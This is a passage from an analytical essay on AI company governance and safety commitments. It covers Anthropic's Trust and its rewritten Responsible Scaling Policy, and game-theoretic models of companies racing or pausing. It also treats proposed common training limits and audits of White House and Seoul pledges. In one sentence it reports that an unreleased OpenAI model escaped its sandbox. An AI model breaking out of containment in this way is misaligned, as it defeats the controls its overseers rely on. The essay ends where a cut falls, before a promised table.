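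Vacancies can also weaken the Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, lists seven board seats as of early October 2026. The Trust was entitled to fill four of them, a majority, but one of those four had been empty since May. The Trust's three directors therefore could not outvote the other three, and Anthropic's chief executive had the power to break a tie.

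A supermajority of Anthropic's investors could also dissolve the Trust. Fried and Reiter call this a "kill switch" and consider it an improvement on OpenAI's design. They argue that guardians whom nobody can dismiss may do too much as well as too little. Their main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Unilever, which bought the company in 2000, agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli manufacturer. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and Unilever instead gave the manufacturer permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. A later parent company introduced term limits that removed three of the directors.

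Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. Altman returned, all but one of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats, and several researchers known for their concern about safety later left.

These cases are a good warning against giving a few people a veto and assuming the mission is then safe, but they are a weaker argument for the kill switch. Fried expects Anthropic's trustees to back off if investors strongly object, which is reassuring for investors. But the Trust matters most for safety when safety would cost investors a great deal, which is also when the trustees would have most reason to back off. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique on the site AI Lab Watch, had already argued that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads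 the newer structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

OpenAI's experience also shows that a charter, however well drafted, governs only one company and can't stop its staff from leaving for another. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but no power over Microsoft, which offered to employ him and his colleagues. Fried and Reiter expect the present directors to remember this, because engineers whose project they stop can take it elsewhere.

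A company has financial obligations to its suppliers as well as its shareholders. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The suppliers will expect payment whatever the trustees think of the next model, so a long pause could threaten the company even if no investor had a vote.

### Reasons on paper

In one respect, companies are easier to judge than people. Kant thought that we cannot see other people's motives and cannot be certain of our own. A company, however, has to record many of its reasons, because hundreds of people need to know what it has decided and why. If the three directors in the example kept minutes, anyone who read them would learn that the board had released a model after finding it dangerous and its safeguards inadequate.

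Such records could help companies give one another assurance. Members of Kant's ethical community can't check one another's sincerity, but companies in an association could in principle compare their test results, board papers and contracts, and look for promises with no staff assigned to carry them out.

Outsiders usually see such documents only when someone has the power to demand them. Anthropic detailed its share structure in a filing required by securities law. In Elon Musk's lawsuit, former OpenAI directors testified that Altman had misled them. But the agreement that governs Anthropic's Trust was not public, as loops pointed out in October, so outsiders could not read the exact terms on which shareholders might dissolve the Trust.

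A company's documents can also mislead. It writes a prospectus for investors and a safety report for critics, and each partly reflects what the company wants those readers to think. Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Minutes may also omit the real reason for a vote. Fried and Reiter admit that OpenAI's directors may have dismissed Altman for reasons other than safety, perhaps because they didn't like him. Records help others learn what a company does, but mainly when they can compare its private documents with its public ones.

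### Kant's league of states

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant described one kind of collective agent, the state, as a moral person, which nobody may acquire or give away like property (8:344). He also wrote that peoples organised as states can be judged like individuals in the state of nature, who harm one another merely by living side by side (8:354). Each state decides for itself what its rights are, and no court has authority over them.

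Kant proposes a voluntary league of states that would protect its members' freedom and keep the peace among them, without public laws or a power to enforce them (8:356). What he says about individuals might lead readers to expect him to conclude instead that states may force one another to live under common laws. Two years later, in the *Doctrine of Right*, he described such a league as a congress that states could dissolve at any time, and contrasted it with the permanent union of the American states (6:351).

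But Kant thought the league was only second best. He wrote that states can rationally leave lawlessness only by accepting public coercive laws and forming a state of states that would eventually include every people on earth. Because states do not want this, they must make do with a league, the "negative surrogate" for a world republic (8:357). He expected the league to hold back war, but with a constant danger that war would break out again.

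Jürgen Habermas considered this position inconsistent, since a league that can't bind its members can't guarantee the peace that Kant wanted from it. Pauline Kleingeld defends Kant in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004). On her reading, individuals in the state of nature have no system of justice to lose when others force them into a state, whereas the citizens of an existing state already have one, however imperfect. If a despot forced a republic into a union, the republic's citizens could lose the freedom their laws had secured. States must therefore join voluntarily. Kleingeld takes the league to be a first step towards a federation that can enforce its laws, which remained Kant's ideal.

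Kant's argument for public law can apply to companies even though, as Altman objected, a business has no inner life for the moral law to govern. A state has none either, and Kant still held that states are in a lawless condition and ought to leave it, so the argument does not depend on a conscience. It requires agents whose choices affect others and who would otherwise be judges in their own case, and AI companies fit that description. His argument for an ethical community is much harder to transfer to companies, because it begins with a human heart that can change and relapse.

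Kant made the league voluntary because outside force might destroy the legal orders of its member states. Companies have no legal orders of their own, so his reason does not support leaving them to regulate themselves through a pact. Delaware law created Anthropic and OpenAI and sets out what their directors owe and to whom. Their charters and trusts distribute power inside the company, but they give outsiders whom a model might harm no vote and no right to go to court. A legislature that regulates these companies therefore does not deprive any people of self-government.

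Congress's failure to act is a fair argument for a pact between companies as a surrogate in the meantime, and Kant would presumably accept it, since he preferred the league to nothing. But he accepted the league as second best because states have no authority above them and refuse to create one. Companies already have governments that can bind them without their consent. Kant's league is a closer model for agreements between governments, for example between the United States and China, whose companies no single legislature can reach.

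### Whether the law may reach inside a company

Kant forbade the state to force people to be virtuous, and an executive might claim the same freedom for a company. Kant did not discuss that claim, but the most plausible inference from his reasons is that his ban protects people and not companies.

One of Kant's reasons was that virtue consists in acting from the right motive, which a threat can't produce. If Altman is right, a company has no such motive for the law to undermine. If French is right, a company has its own reasons, but they come from its policies and charter, which the law can change without contradiction. The attorneys general did roughly this when they made OpenAI put safety before profit. A legislature could similarly require every frontier developer to have a board committee that can stop a release. It would then be prescribing something like a company's character, which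 Kant thought a legislature may not do to a citizen.

The inference matters only for rules about a company's internal aims and organisation, since ordinary safety rules govern conduct.

A more serious objection is that companies are made of people, who may have come together to pursue a moral ideal. Kant thought that the state should not dictate a church's beliefs or internal arrangements, though it may prevent the church from disturbing the public peace. Anthropic's founders could say that their company began with a conviction about AI and deserves similar respect.

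The comparison with a church gives companies less than they would want. A church's protection comes from its members' freedom to believe and worship, and a law about release committees leaves employees free to believe what they like about AI. A law that made employees swear they cared about safety would be different, because it would be an attempt to coerce individual people. List and Pettit, who go further than most philosophers in treating groups as agents, similarly hold that a group should have only those rights that serve the interests of individual people, including people outside the group.

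## Whether a company can hold back when its rivals do not

A company that delays a model to make it safer may lose customers, staff and investors to a rival that doesn't wait. Whether it can delay and still compete depends on what its rivals are likely to do and how much they could gain by racing ahead of it.

### An assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two companies must each decide whether to be careful, by delaying a model until its safeguards are ready, or to race. The table shows what each outcome is worth to a company, counting profits and anything else it cares about. The numbers are invented and leave out effects on the public, who might lose far more than either company.

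| | The rival is careful | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company is careful | 4 | 0 |
| The company races | 3 | 2 |

Each company does best when both are careful. But a company that is careful while its rival races gets nothing, so a company that expects its rival to race should race too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each company is like Kant's property owner, who need not respect other people's property without assurance that they will respect his.

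If the rival is careful with probability q, being careful is worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), which equals 2 + q. Care therefore pays when:

4q > 2 + q, or q > 2/3

More rivals make it harder for a company to hold back. Suppose it has five rivals, and the result is spoiled if even one of them races. The company would then hold back only if the chance that all five are careful is above 2/3. If each is careful with probability p, independently of the others, p⁵ must be above 2/3, so p must be above about 92%. If p were 90%, the chance that all five were careful would be only 59%, and the company would race. However, rivals who watch one another do not decide independently. If all five were sure to make the same choice, a p of 67% would be enough.

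An association can help companies in an assurance game, because they already want to be careful together and only need to know that the others will be. Members learn little from one another's promises, because even a company that plans to race has a reason to promise to be careful. If the promise persuades its rival to be careful, the company gets 3 instead of 2. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about similar games in 1990. Members would learn more from seeing one another's test results.

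*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, describes how an association might do this. When a model fails a set of safety tests, its developer pauses some of its research, and the other developers hear about it and pause related work too. Everyone resumes only after reaching certain safety thresholds. In the loosest version, only public pressure makes companies comply. In stricter versions, they agree in advance to pause, or a single auditor tests all their models. The auditor would help most in an assurance game, since each company would otherwise have to take its rivals' word for their results.

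The 3 in the table might instead be 5, for example if the first company to release a model can win most of the market. Each company then does better by racing, whether its rival races (2 instead of 0) or is careful (5 instead of 4). Both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and better information doesn't solve it, because a company that is certain its rival will be careful still gains by racing.

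A penalty can solve this problem. With a fine above 1, racing against a careful rival is worth less than the 4 a company gets when both are careful, so two careful companies have no reason to change course. If the fine is below 2, they still need to trust each other, because a company that expects its rival to race will race as well and pay the fine. At a fine of 1.5, care is the better choice only if the rival is careful with probability above one half. With a fine above 2, care is best whatever the rival does. These figures assume that every company that races pays the fine. If a regulator catches only half of them, the fines have to be twice as large.

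Companies that compete repeatedly can also escape the dilemma by threatening to retaliate. If one company races, the other can race in every later round, so the first gains 1 now but loses 2 in each round after that. The threat is enough to deter racing if each round matters at least a third as much as the one before. It fails if companies can race in secret, or if one round of racing gives the winner a permanent lead or causes a catastrophe.

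Conscience can also change the payoffs. A company that would be ashamed to exploit a careful rival might value doing so at 3 instead of 5, and if both companies felt this way, they would be in an assurance game. But a conscientious company that holds back while its rival races still gets 0, and it may think the public loses too if the less careful company now leads the field.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

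Anthropic changed its mind about this problem over the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version, from September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels, sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards, whether or not other companies did the same.

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it from the start to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, where AI could help with the defence.

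In October 2024, Anthropic made the exception much wider, so that it no longer required a malicious competitor. The company might now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. In return, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to act.

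Few readers seem to have noticed the difference. The exception was in a footnote, and the May 2025 version still opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic made a smaller change in that version. It had planned to protect its model weights against most insiders, but the standard no longer required protection against any sophisticated insider. Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. It may be right, but it made the change in the same month it first had to meet the standard.

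### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It blamed a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly on its own but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. It argued that if one developer paused while the others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while the more careful companies would no longer be in a position to study how to make AI safe. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

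Anthropic claims that pausing alone could be bad for the world as well as for the company, which adds a moral argument to the 0 in the table. The claim is plausible if the company's rivals are close behind and less careful. It is weaker if the company could still do useful safety research on its existing models while paused, or if the pause alarmed governments into acting.

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help experts develop new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as those it already uses and to apply them to more kinds of request. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which developers should be able to argue strongly that even a well-funded group could not steal a model or get round its safeguards. Meeting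 that standard would probably require roughly the fourth of the think tank RAND's five security levels, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states.

The gap is similar for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all its critical development work, and have at least one outside expert review its risk reports. It recommends that a developer also show that no insider, including its chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says of its recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

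Anthropic has partly replaced the old promise with risk reports and a roadmap. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. If the case for going ahead with a model depends partly on competitors' models being dangerous too, the report must compare Anthropic's safeguards with theirs and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. The roadmap lists safety goals, which Anthropic describes as ambitious but achievable rather than as hard commitments.

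By 2 April, five weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic had already met two of the goals by launching its ambitious security projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is a modest achievement, and Anthropic replaced that goal with more detailed ones. A roadmap like this can keep a company working on safety, but the company doesn't have to stop anything if it misses a goal.

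### What Anthropic promises if its rivals are careful

Appendix A of the July 2026 version of the policy contains three competitor-contingent commitments, which bind Anthropic only if its rivals are in a certain position. "Highly capable" here means that a model has reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
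| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and delay development and release until it can |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying anything |

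The table omits the most important case, in which several companies are close together and one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic has made no commitment to delay in that case. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. Since April it has also stated explicitly that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but it would have that freedom without a policy.

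Anthropic's promise to use a clear lead for safety deserves more credit than critics usually give it. A company with such a lead can be careful at little risk. However, the promise applies only while the lead lasts. If Anthropic is three months ahead and stops development, its rivals will catch up in about three months, and it may then resume even if the danger remains.

Matching careful competitors is what a sensible player would do in an assurance game, but the commitment applies only when a company has strong evidence about every relevant rival. Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in, and will have to use its best judgement. If all six leading companies adopted the same commitment, they might all be careful, but they could also all race without breaking it, because none of them would have the evidence about the others that would oblige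 it to stop. Anthropic responds that companies should invest in showing their precautions to one another, as it intends to do.

The definition of "highly capable" also delays the two commitments that involve stopping. The threshold for automated research is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement. In July, Anthropic settled a doubtful case by revising the threshold to exclude situations where AI speeds up research dramatically but other causes slow it down, leaving overall progress steady. A model could therefore be dangerous in other ways, such as by helping people make weapons, without bringing either commitment into force.

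### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0 at Anthropic, helped invent such policies in 2023, before he joined the company. He says he never expected them to produce a large voluntary pause. He wanted them to push companies to work on safeguards, to try out practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

In his view, the old policy did the first of these well only when the target was difficult but within reach. The pressure to block requests for help with weapons got many busy teams at Anthropic to cooperate on work they would otherwise have neglected. But Anthropic's leaders thought its models might reach the thresholds for the later security targets within about two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to protect the models from the best-equipped states by then without a pause that might last for years. He concluded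 that staff were preparing for a standard the company could not meet and should not try to meet alone.

He also doubts that a lone pause would alarm governments, and expects that in the present political climate it would make Anthropic look deluded and help its competitors raise money and recruit. He argues that a company in the lead is better placed to propose that everyone slow down. He accepts that a lone pause could be right in some circumstances, but doesn't trust himself to define them in advance, and thinks a company bound to a badly chosen rule may do harm by following it.

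Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, at least for now. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If he means that these companies would rather have everyone race than everyone be careful, neither of the games above describes their situation. An association would then have nothing to offer them, and only a penalty or a change in their preferences would slow them down. This is a good reason not to rely on one company pausing alone, and it supports binding law even more strongly.

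One weakness in Karnofsky's case is that Anthropic gave up the promise before any rival had forced it to choose. It could have kept the promise, with its exception, until that happened. Karnofsky answers that teams need to know now whether to work towards achievable goals or towards whatever would make the risk very low. That explains why Anthropic wanted a roadmap, but not why it couldn't publish one and still promise to stop if the danger became unacceptable.

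### A broken promise, or an honest one

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but viewed it more favourably as they studied it. They saw three options for Anthropic: keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and then use the exception, or drop it openly and offer more information instead. They preferred the last, partly because a company relying on the exception would be tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

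By their account, Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if its competitors did not keep up. It now begins with weaker ones for future models and will strengthen them if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead. They expect the public to react less strongly if a company reports that a risk is unacceptable and defends the release anyway than if it breaks a promise to pause. They thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and that if collective action was the problem, it should have been pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic has pushed harder since, as Amodei's essays of September and November show.

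Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He credits Anthropic with admitting the change before it had to act on it, but he thinks the change broke promises that people had relied on when deciding whether to work for the company or support it. He quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger scolding a critic for doubting when the company would pause, because the policy's conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, an allusion to Odysseus, whose sailors tied him up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

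Hubinger replies that he had said where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. The policy always allowed revisions, so Anthropic broke no rule by revising it. But the comparison with Odysseus tied to the mast makes no sense if he can untie himself. Employees who made this comparison gave outsiders a false idea of how firm the commitment was, and Anthropic benefited from the resulting trust.

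Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wants the company to answer for having made the promise. This seems fair whether or not a pause would have been wise. Each company in an assurance game needs to know what its rivals will do, and a written policy is one of the few things they can all read. After February 2026, a rival has less reason to count on any safety policy that its author can rewrite, including Anthropic's new commitments about competitors.

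Mowshowitz slightly overstates his case when he describes Anthropic as now willing to cross dangerous thresholds first unless others commit not to. His description leaves out Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead. But he is right about the more likely case, in which several companies reach a threshold at nearly the same time.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's safeguards, like Anthropic's, depend partly on its competitors. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI could relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It also committed to not meaningfully increasing the overall risk of severe harm and to keeping its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

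Google DeepMind argued in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that some precautions do society much less good unless all the relevant companies take them. It therefore presented these precautions as recommendations for the industry, and said that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

The policies differ in whether a company must adopt safeguards before its rivals do. OpenAI began with a set of safeguards and could lower them after a rival's release, while Google DeepMind could wait for its rivals before adopting some safeguards. Anthropic's 2024 policy resembled OpenAI's. Its 2026 policy is closer to Google DeepMind's, but adds a promise about what Anthropic will do when it is ahead.

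OpenAI's conditions are the easiest for outsiders to check, because the company must announce an adjustment and can be asked to defend it. However, a company may not need much protection to stay more protective than a careless rival. And if five companies each relax their safeguards, each may truthfully report that its own change adds little to an existing risk, even though the five changes together add a great deal. Google DeepMind's clause avoids that problem, but companies that all wait for one another may wait indefinitely.

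### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI has since provided some evidence that a leading company can pause on its own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026), OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, later wrote that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI also put off selling shares to the public in 2026 while it worked on safety.

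Fauchet (2026), an engineering professor, argues in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that a company with a stricter standard than its rivals "simply falls behind them". OpenAI's pauses are evidence against a claim this broad. They suggest that a company with many customers and a strong position can survive a delay.

But the pauses are limited evidence of how far conscience can restrain a company. The August pause followed an accident, which gave OpenAI legal and commercial reasons to stop as well as moral ones. The company was also short of computing power. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) notes that OpenAI had suspended new sign-ups for its $200 subscription because of heavy use of its Astra model. Pausing training can free computers for paying customers, so this pause may have cost OpenAI less than it would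 have at another time. And a pause of weeks is weak evidence that a company would wait for years, as Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old promise might require.

OpenAI didn't want to keep pausing alone either. Siddiqui reports that Altman talked to staff in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies.

### Asking to be bound together

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic among the signers, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Signing required little of them, since they did not promise to slow down themselves, but people who expected to win a race would not normally ask the government to help slow it.

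Their statement suggests that the signatories would prefer everyone being careful to everyone racing. Companies would have that preference in both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, so the statement doesn't show whether an association would be enough. A company might sincerely want a joint slowdown and still cheat if the others kept to it. A large enough penalty works in both games, while an association that can only inform its members works only in the assurance game. If nobody knows which game the companies are playing, that is a reason to prefer the penalty, provided that the regulator can tell who is racing.

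Amodei set out a fuller plan in September. Besides the outside evaluators described earlier, who would have offices, badges and company laptops, he called for common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, agreed between companies with the help of democratic governments. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, summarise his four levels of agreement with countries such as China, from easiest to hardest:

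- a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons
- testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body
- a speed limit on AI that improves itself
- a substantial limit on the overall rate of development, or even a pause

Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and could make AI much safer. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. A modest limit may also be easier to agree on, as a change to the payoffs in the assurance game illustrates. Suppose that a modest limit is worth 3.5 to each company if both respect it, instead of 4, but that a company betrayed by its rival gets 1.5 instead of 0. If the payoffs from racing stay the same, each company needs to be only more than 50% confident that the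 other will respect the limit, instead of more than 67%.

Altman supported the idea of outside evaluators and promised that OpenAI would follow. He added that slower development would be worth the drawbacks, and that companies could start on safety without waiting for a law or an exemption from antitrust rules, which restrict agreements between competitors. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a handful of powerful companies in one country would set the limits for everyone. Gomez has a commercial interest in this, since smaller companies could suffer under rules written by larger ones, but his objection is sound because an agreement that solves the companies' problem may not suit anyone else. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that companies and governments could coordinate at all in the present state of the world.

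OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reached a similar view in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but that this would not be enough. He believed that no company understood its models well enough to keep scaling them at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards. He also wanted companies' safety frameworks to develop into widely mandated rules that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

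### Pachocki's common limits

In November, Pachocki proposed that developers all commit not to cross the same first limit on their models' ability until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Further limits would follow. Developers currently read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, a method Pachocki says is becoming less reliable, and his example of a milestone was a successor to it.

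He would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage as tokens, usually words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The log of perplexity, also called the loss, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction.

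The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further major abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%. At 0.76 the probability is 47%, and at 0.69 it is 50%. Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what the models can do, which is why Pachocki thinks tracking loss could give warning of abilities that nobody is testing for.

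Companies can't compare their scores directly, however. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 99. If one company divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.99 and 0.76. On OpenAI's scale, the first would look like GPT-3.5 and the second like a model that solves open problems. Measuring the loss per letter instead of per token would fix this.

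A harder problem to fix is that each company measures its models' loss on its own private code, as Anthropic's cofounder Jared Kaplan noted in a reply on 4 December. The companies would need to test on the same text. If that text were public, it could end up in a model's training data, and the model would then score well by remembering it. Someone outside the companies would probably have to keep the text secret and run the test.

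Kaplan's main objection is that companies could obey the limit and still make their models more capable. Perplexity measures a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the company rewards the model for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan argues that if companies limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

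This is a serious problem for a limit based on perplexity alone. Pachocki proposed combining it with other measurements, so the objection is a reason to choose those carefully, not to give up on common limits. Kaplan also wants evaluators working inside the companies, where they could see how much reinforcement learning a company was doing, which no test of prediction would reveal. Pachocki had written in September that outside auditors or governments could enforce shared standards, but according to The Rupture Brief, OpenAI's November essays include no outside check. Without one, each company would measure its own distance from the limit, and its rivals would have to trust the result.

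## Whether companies do what they promised

Most earlier promises depend on companies' honesty as much as Pachocki's common limits would. The oldest are more than three years old, so outsiders can begin to judge how well companies have kept them.

### The White House commitments

The most thorough check covers the eight commitments that companies began making to the White House in July 2023. Wang and colleagues turned them into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own words. For example, they split the commitment on risks to society into four questions: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

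The study used only evidence that each of 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 answers. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest.

The companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI did best with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, and Apple did worst with 4, or 13%. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had had at least 15 months. The averages also varied widely between commitments:

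| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Report on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Test models for dangers, including with outside experts | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

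The top score is somewhat inflated because companies that make no audio or images passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, still the highest. Wang and colleagues report that eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on protecting model weights. But Palantir, one of the eleven, has full marks in their detailed scores. Counting those marks would raise the average for protecting weights to 23%, still the lowest.

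The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. The companies that signed in July 2023 also averaged more than those that signed in September, 69% against 45%, but the July group consisted of the six forum members and Inflection, which scored 37%.

The forum may help its members keep their promises, since it publishes technical reports partly for that purpose. But Wang and colleagues suspect the July signatories' business practices simply fitted the commitments better. Membership also raised scores directly, because one of the 30 questions was whether a company belonged to a forum that shares information about risks.

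### What a zero means

Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they were doing. On the other seven, a zero means Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, so the company may have kept its promise without saying so publicly.

How much silence counts against a company depends on the promise. Suppose that 60% of companies keep a certain promise and that 90% of those publish evidence of it, while companies that break it publish nothing. The chance that a silent company has kept its promise is then:

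(0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4) ≈ 13%

If only 30% of the companies that keep the promise publish evidence, the chance is 51%. Rewards for reporting flaws are closer to the 90% case, because people have to know about a reward to claim it. Protecting weights is closer to the 30% case, because details of a company's security could help a thief. A zero on rewards, which eight companies received, is therefore stronger evidence of a broken promise than a zero on weights. Still, companies could probably say more about security than they do, since for each of the three questions about weights, at least one company had published enough to earn the point.

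The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable step towards a commitment, even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child protection groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

Some companies may have scored low without breaking a promise. The July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model without checking whether the commitments covered it.

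The scores also do not show how much the promises changed companies' behavior. Wang and colleagues did not compare the companies with their own earlier conduct or with companies that had signed nothing. A company that had tested its models for years earned the same point as one that started because of its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report on each commitment within about six months of making it and explain what they did because of it.

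### Who has published a safety framework

The promise companies made in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the February 2025 Paris summit is much easier to check. A company that published no framework by then broke the promise, whatever it did in private.

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a framework, according to METR. Six have not: Mistral AI in France, Inflection AI in the United States, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM has summarised its existing AI governance but has not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Zhang and colleagues count both among the eight companies that have not kept the promise.

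MiniMax and 01.AI had little time to meet the deadline. MLex (2025) reported on 7 February, just before the summit, that they were joining the commitments along with Nvidia and the American company Magic. But MiniMax and 01.AI have had well over a year since then, and Nvidia and Magic have published frameworks.

None of the three Chinese signatories has kept the promise. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese developers generally see safety as a matter of complying with the law, so they may see little point in writing a policy that no regulator requires. China's own voluntary commitments have also produced little public evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations. But five of the eight companies without a framework are not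 Chinese, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes compliance with the Seoul commitments as patchy worldwide.

To keep the Seoul commitments, a company also has to follow the framework it publishes. Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording often makes it hard to judge whether a company has done so. Most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken a promise only to consider a pause. All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

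Outsiders rely heavily on companies for evidence that the companies follow their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed xAI's framework as substantially implemented. In 2026 the institute listed it as still in progress, but xAI didn't answer that year's survey, so the change may mean only that the institute had less information.

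### The latest independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The table shows these grades alongside the companies' record on the Seoul promise.

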